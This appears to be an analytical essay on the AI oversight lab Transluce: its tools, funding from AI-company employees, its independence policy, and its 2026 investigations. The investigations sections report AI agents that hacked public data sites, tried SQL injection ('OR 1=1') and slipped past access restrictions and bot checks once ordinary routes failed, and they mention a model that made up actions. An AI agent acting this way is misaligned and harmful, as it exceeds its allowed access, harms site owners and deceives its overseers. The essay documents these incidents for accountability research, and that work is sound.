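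Llama's refusals of harmful requests usually cited the user's safety, but about half the time the decoder gave legal liability as the reason. A concept related to legal matters was among the most active in 48 of 50 refusals. The automatic description of that concept also covers full stops and references to future events, so the concept might be active in almost any text. The 48 cases can't be interpreted without knowing how often it is active when Llama answers a harmless question.

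Huang and colleagues found that the quality of the method's concepts stopped improving much after about 100 million tokens of training. With enough data, standard sparse autoencoders (a common tool for extracting concepts from activations) outperformed the new encoder when allowed to use 50 concepts at a time. The researchers concluded that sparse autoencoders may still provide the best dictionary of concepts.

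All these experiments used a model with eight billion parameters. Transluce turned to far larger models in August 2026 with *Scaling Activation Oracles to Trillion-Parameter Models*. In July, *Foundation Models for Oversight* (Steinhardt, 2026) listed questions an oversight assistant should be able to answer, such as whether a model has an objective it wouldn't admit to. Steinhardt presented this assistant as something the lab still had to build.

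### Adoption and its effect on oversight

Transluce reported on Manifund that over 25 organisations were using Docent, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, the independent evaluators METR and Apollo, government evaluators and the investment firm Bridgewater. It also reported over 12,000 downloads of its neuron descriptions. These figures show interest, but "using" could mean anything from a brief trial to daily work, and one person can download a file many times. The lab also noted that its o3 report drew more views on social media than OpenAI's official release, which shows that the report reached the public but not that OpenAI changed anything.

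The most important use on the list is the pre-release safety analysis of Claude 4, Anthropic's 2025 generation of models. Transluce wrote that Docent was part of this analysis, but didn't describe what Docent found or whether the findings affected the release. The claim is good evidence that a leading developer trusted the tool, but it does little to show that the model became safer.

The clearest evidence of better oversight comes from the tests that Docent helped to correct, since a regulator or customer who relies on a wrong score may misjudge a model. Government experience supports the general approach. *Analyzing Transcripts from AI Agent Evaluations*, from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, describes how the center built its own AI tools for analysing transcripts and used them to find and fix cheating in its evaluations. There is no comparable public case of a developer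 delaying or changing a model because of Transluce's work, though there may have been some, since such decisions are hard to see from outside.

Neel Nanda, who works on interpretability at Google DeepMind, was one of two prominent researchers who endorsed the lab in comments on its Manifund page. He wrote that Transluce "has a good hit rate" at identifying important problems early, called Docent influential and praised the concept decoders. He also mentioned the lab's argument that researchers can trace a model's circuits, the chains of components behind a behaviour, using ordinary neurons. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026), first released as a report in November 2025, makes that case. Nanda's approval of this simpler alternative to sparse autoencoders is somewhat more persuasive because he co-wrote Gemma Scope, a large collection of them.

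Ethan Perez, a researcher at Anthropic, singled out the investigator agents and the automated testing of safeguards, and called the lab's work "among the best safety research out there". Both men are well placed to judge the research, but they work for companies that use Docent and develop frontier models, and they were commenting on a request for donations. Neither described a case in which the tools had made an AI system safer.

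## Fundraising and independence in 2025 and 2026

Nanda and Perez were commenting on an appeal that Transluce posted on Manifund around December 2025. The appeal is undated, but a copy from 22 November 2026 shows their comments as 11 months old, and Transluce lists an "End-of-Year Fundraiser" under 17 December 2025.

### The Manifund appeal

Transluce wanted to raise $11 million "for this year", including $2 million through Manifund. "This year" would literally mean 2025, in which case the lab might already have had most of the money. But charities often use year-end appeals to fund the next year's budget, so Transluce may have meant 2026. It is also unclear how much the lab raised.

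The lab gave a rough split of how it would spend the money:

| Purpose | Share | Amount at $11 million |
|---|---|---|
| Existing research, including new engineers and ten times the computing budget | 60% | $6.6 million |
| Evaluations of new models and of risks such as manipulation and harm to mental health | 15% | $1.65 million |
| Governance and public accountability | 10% | $1.1 million |
| New efforts, such as the side effects of fine-tuning | 10% | $1.1 million |
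| Overhead | 5% | $0.55 million |

Most of this was for building tools. Less than a sixth was to go to evaluations, where a donor's ties to an AI developer matter most. Transluce told donors that if it failed, it would probably be through moderate success, such as building popular tools that didn't fundamentally change how people understand AI.

Transluce earned about 20% of its funding in 2025. AI developers paid it nothing directly that year, so the earned income presumably came from governments and other companies. One client was the EU AI Office, which oversees the European Union's rules for general-purpose AI models.

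### Donations from Anthropic and OpenAI employees

In 2025, Transluce received 32% of its revenue from the personal holdings of Anthropic employees and 6% from those of OpenAI employees, all as unrestricted donations. If earned revenue was about 20% of the 2025 total, employees of these two companies gave nearly half of the donated money.

The dollar amounts behind these shares can only be guessed until the lab's 2025 tax return is public. Steinhardt signed the 2024 return in mid-November 2025, and on the same schedule the 2025 return would only just have reached the IRS by December 2026. If 2025 revenue was the same as in 2024, about $6.9 million, Anthropic employees gave about $2.2 million and OpenAI employees about $415,000. If it was $11 million, they gave about $3.5 million and $660,000 respectively.

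The percentages also don't show how many people gave. Transluce could easily absorb the loss of one donor if 50 Anthropic employees supplied the 32%, but if two or three people supplied most of it, one who stopped giving in anger could cost the lab several salaries. Publishing the number of donors or the size of the largest gift would help distinguish these cases without naming anyone.

### The independence policy and its definitions

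Transluce published the shares in its independence policy, which it last updated on 3 November 2026. Under the policy, the lab may also take money from AI developers, including as payment for evaluations. It had done no paid evaluations by that date. If it does one, it must disclose the payment, and so must the developer, including when the developer uses the result to satisfy a regulator. The lab may accept free computing credits if it discloses them in the research that used them. As an organisation, it owns no equity in AI developers.

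When Transluce publishes findings about a system, it must also disclose whether it has received money from the system's developer, the developer's immediate competitors, or employees of any of them. Including competitors is important because someone reading a harsh report on an OpenAI model should know that Anthropic employees gave the lab a lot of money, and the other way round.

The published percentages leave out donors who left an AI developer before giving, even if they still own its stock. If an engineer left Anthropic in January with $20 million in shares and gave Transluce $1 million in February, the gift wouldn't count, even though the engineer's wealth would still depend on Anthropic's success. Gifts from outside investors in Anthropic or employees' spouses apparently wouldn't count either. A $50 gift from an Amazon warehouse worker would count, because Amazon is on the policy's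 list of AI developers. The policy tracks employment, but the concern is financial interest, so 38% probably understates the share of money from people with a stake in AI developers.

The rules for Transluce's own people have similar gaps. They may not evaluate a developer in which they have a significant financial interest, including one held through a spouse or dependent, but the policy does not define "significant". It does define "direct equity", a term none of its rules use. That definition may be left over from an earlier draft.

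The bar also applies to each company separately, so a researcher with a large holding in Anthropic can't evaluate Claude but could evaluate ChatGPT, even though a bad result for OpenAI might be good for Anthropic. The researcher would still have to report potential conflicts, but Transluce has considerable discretion over how to respond, and could use a recusal or extra scrutiny.

### AEF-1 and the AI Evaluator Forum

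Transluce wrote the policy to be consistent with AEF-1, a standard for third-party evaluators that the AI Evaluator Forum published on 4 December 2025. The forum is a network of twelve organisations, and Transluce's *Governance* page describes the lab as the forum's founder and chair. Professions often set their own standards, but Transluce's compliance with a standard it helped to write is weaker evidence of independence than an outside audit would be.

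AEF-1 sets minimum conditions for an evaluator's access, transparency and independence, and includes a checklist for evaluators to fill in. The developer must not have organisational or financial control over the evaluator. The evaluator must publish and follow a conflict-of-interest policy and disclose potential conflicts relevant to each evaluation.

In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026), the researcher Joe Bak-Coleman argues that these rules have many loopholes. He notes that the checklist asks whether evaluation staff "simultaneously work for" the developer or a direct competitor. Someone who quit the developer last month, or who has a job offer from it, can truthfully answer no. By contrast, the journal *PNAS* asks researchers to declare competing interests from the previous 48 months.

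One of Bak-Coleman's examples is Luke Hewitt, who consulted for OpenAI on the risks of AI persuasion and is listed as a contributor to its GPT-4o system card. He later co-wrote Transluce's report on mental health, which evaluated GPT-4o among other models. Most journal editors would want authors to declare this kind of tie, though there is no sign that it affected the findings, and someone who knows a model well may be better at evaluating it.

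In another example, METR assessed Anthropic while one of METR's evaluators was talking to the company about a job, and it recorded "No" under simultaneous employment. Bak-Coleman cites METR's own disclosures for the job talks, so METR told readers more than the checklist required. That reflects well on METR but supports his criticism of the checklist.

His point about recent employment is hard to answer, and a look-back period would be easy to add. He also complained that AEF-1 is about 19 pages long, while the conflict-of-interest policy that many medical journals use is about one page. This complaint matters less, because AEF-1 also covers access to models and transparency. He objected as well that the standard lets an evaluator's donors have undisclosed stakes in AI companies. Transluce does somewhat better by publishing the share of its revenue that comes from developers' employees, but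 that figure leaves out donors who own shares in AI companies and work elsewhere.

### Can donors influence the results?

In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (2026), Bak-Coleman made a broader complaint about where the money comes from. He described a pattern in which billionaires invest in AI companies and fund charities, the charities set up evaluators, and staff move between all three. Rajiv Dattani, for instance, was a founding advisor at Transluce and is now on METR's board. Bak-Coleman asked how people would feel if the companies were BP and Shell and the evaluators had names like "Cleaner Futures". He also borrowed a test from METR's own policy, which is whether an outsider who knew every detail of the conflict of interest would have materially less trust in the assessment.

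Many people would probably trust Transluce somewhat less if they learned that employees of one AI company supplied almost a third of its revenue. Even if donors have no editorial control, staff who hope for further gifts may hesitate to publish something that would upset those donors, and nobody outside the lab would see that hesitation. The gifts are unrestricted, but that doesn't help much because it applies only to money the lab already has.

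Donors also choose which labs to support. Anthropic employees presumably gave to Transluce because they liked its research. If people like them become the main funders of AI evaluation, labs that share their view of the risks will grow faster than others, even if no donor tries to change a finding.

Some of these concerns have good answers. The donors were individuals, and people who work at AI companies and worry about AI have an obvious reason to pay for outside scrutiny. Their employers can't cancel these personal donations as they could a contract. Transluce has also published unflattering findings about its donors' employers. In 2025, the same year that OpenAI employees supplied 6% of its revenue, Transluce reported that OpenAI's o3 made up actions.

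The field's dependence on AI wealth is likely to grow. Stan (2026) reported in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that Alexander Berger, the chief executive of Coefficient Giving, expects this wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI list their shares. A listing makes it much easier for employees to sell shares or give them away. Berger's figure is a modelled projection for all causes, and only a small part would go to evaluators. But Transluce's $11 million target is less than 0.03% of that figure, so even a tiny fraction could greatly increase the lab's budget.

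Stan argued that independent scrutiny of AI is becoming "a derivative of frontier AI valuations". If so, a fall in AI companies' share prices would hurt many evaluators at once, whatever the quality of their work. Evaluators would also have an interest in the industry doing well. This incentive would be weak for any one evaluator, since a single report is unlikely to move a large AI company's share price, but it would apply to nearly everyone in the field.

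The alternatives to personal donations also have problems. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture to embed evaluators inside the company, and that Anthropic acknowledged pooled or government funding would be better. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI*, published in Tech Policy Press, called philanthropy "unpredictable and insufficient" and proposed that frontier companies pay into a common fund. In *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse*, the Federation of American Scientists (2026) proposed a body that would both handle funding and accredit evaluators. Either arrangement would weaken the link between a developer and its evaluator. Until one exists, personal donations are probably less compromising than fees from the company being tested, if the lab discloses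 them.

### The 2026 investigations

Transluce's 2026 publications give some evidence of how it treats its donors' employers. Its research list has an essay on oversight assistants from 6 January, then nothing until July. Between July and early November it has fifteen entries, including a mental health evaluation, a study of the information frontier models have about their users, and a series on AI agents acting on the public internet.

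The first investigation in that series came out on 23 September. In *Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net*, Cable, Chiu and colleagues (2026) studied public records from a security service that scans web addresses. Agents with restricted internet access had used the service to reach pages they couldn't open themselves. On 6 March, an agent looking for Thai drug-enforcement statistics requested the data directly, then tried a service that converts web pages to text, and finally embedded a custom program in a web address.

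In May and June, agents also tried to hack three providers of public data: the University of New Mexico's digital library, the statistics site Data USA, and the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. Their tasks had nothing to do with hacking, but they resorted to it when ordinary ways of getting the data failed. Cable and colleagues linked the attempts on Data USA and the Australian institute to a swarm of agents that OpenAI had confirmed as its own. The researchers saw no evidence that any attempt succeeded, though their records were incomplete.

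A week later, Cable, Chiu and colleagues reported in *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites* (2026) more than 200,000 requests to a US Department of Education website on 17 June. In one request, the agents added "OR 1=1", a condition that is always true. A badly protected database might return every record in response, but this site did not. The requests matched a Google benchmark question about school counsellors and racial bullying, so the agents were probably taking a test of web research. More than 10,000 requests had a tag beginning with "oai", which points to OpenAI but isn't conclusive by itself.

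The researchers also found 899 requests to Library and Archives Canada, 13 of which carried attacks. The requests apparently came from agents looking for divorce records from 1905 to 1911. The tactics resembled those of OpenAI's agents, but the researchers did not confidently attribute the requests to the company. Other agents had used aggressive methods short of hacking on the websites of the White House, several federal departments and five states. The data did not show agents obtaining any non-public information.

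OpenAI didn't dispute the main findings. On the day of the first report, Australia's prime minister announced that OpenAI agents had infiltrated several government websites, and the company acknowledged its involvement. Two days later, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had interacted unexpectedly with Securities and Exchange Commission websites and Census Bureau data. Transluce had brought OpenAI new details about the agents' activity on US government sites, according to *OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites* (Huamani and Burke, 2026). OpenAI said it was reviewing Transluce's report. The Department of Education found no impact on its website or databases, and Canada had no indication that its systems were compromised, according to *AI agents tried to hack a Canadian government website, research firm says* (Reuters, 2026).

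These reports are good evidence that donations from OpenAI employees did not stop Transluce from publishing findings that embarrass OpenAI. They are much weaker evidence about the influence of donations from Anthropic employees, who gave five times as much. Embarrassing reports about OpenAI do Anthropic no harm and might help it, so a suspicious reader could see the series as work that Anthropic's employees would have wanted to fund.

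The details don't really support that suspicion. The researchers were following a swarm that OpenAI had already admitted to, and they were cautious where the evidence was thin. The company Asymmetric Security also investigated the activity, using only public data. *Rogue Agents Investigation* (Majid, Sosnoski and colleagues, 2026) reported successful access to staging environments, which are test versions of websites. Some records were erased or inaccessible, so public information couldn't rule out access to sensitive data. Transluce left out some of this material, which would have made OpenAI look worse.

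In October, volunteers working with the lab extended the series to other developers. They reported on Transluce's *Incident Investigations* page that MiniMax and GLM models from China and xAI's Grok 4.5 tried to get around registration and bot checks at the US Environmental Protection Agency during benchmark runs. The volunteers didn't establish that any attempt succeeded. No entry in the series names an Anthropic model, although in 2025 Transluce had broken the safeguards of every frontier system it tested, presumably including one of Anthropic's. A critical investigation of Claude agents would more directly test the lab's independence from its largest known group of donors.

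Both September reports list the researchers' employers at the top, including the companies Corridor and AIUC, but neither introduction mentions the donations from OpenAI and Anthropic employees. The current policy requires Transluce to disclose such funding "with its results", so a note at the end would be enough, though most readers of a long technical report never reach the end. The rule also may not cover these reports, because it applies to evaluations of a particular AI system and the researchers were studying traces that unidentified agents had left online. Transluce could remove this doubt by applying the rule to every report that names a developer.

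The lab's November work is less closely related to this dispute. Fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on a smaller set of examples, can change behaviour unrelated to those examples. On 4 November Transluce published *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, and two days later *Scaling Laws for Finetuning Effect Prediction*. Reliable predictions of these effects would let developers reject harmful training data before using it. The Manifund appeal had sought money for this work, among other new efforts.

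### Working inside OpenAI

On 13 November, Transluce agreed to send staff to work at OpenAI for six weeks from early December. They will assess the company's internal tests for problems such as deception, with access to several models, including at least one that only OpenAI uses. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the terms. OpenAI pays no fee but covers the computing and provides devices and workspace. It must approve each team member and decides on requests for more access.

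Transluce keeps editorial control of its report, with two large exceptions. OpenAI can ask it to remove intellectual property and other non-public information, and Transluce can't publish any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. A safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will get the full report, and Transluce may tell the public if redactions meaningfully affected its conclusions.

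The arrangement meets at least some of the conditions in the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter that more than 100 people signed in September. The signatories wanted embedded evaluators to have no other significant commercial business with frontier developers and no payment that depends on their findings. They also wanted evaluators to have full editorial control, which is harder to reconcile with OpenAI's restrictions on publication. The letter's minimum conditions for independence don't mention donations from a developer's employees.

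OpenAI chose four assessors for this first phase. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the partners but pointed out that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised evaluators the same access as employees. Transluce acknowledges that its access is not comparable to employees' access.

OpenAI's control over access may give it more influence over Transluce than its employees' donations do. Transluce hopes to return in early 2027 for a broader assessment, but the two sides have not yet agreed on terms, so the lab has a reason to keep a good relationship with the company while it writes the first report. Transluce has promised to publish which access requests OpenAI granted or refused, which should make some of that pressure visible.

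The announcement links to the independence policy but doesn't mention the 6% from OpenAI employees or the 32% from Anthropic employees. The policy requires the final report to disclose that the lab has received money from employees of both companies, but not how much.
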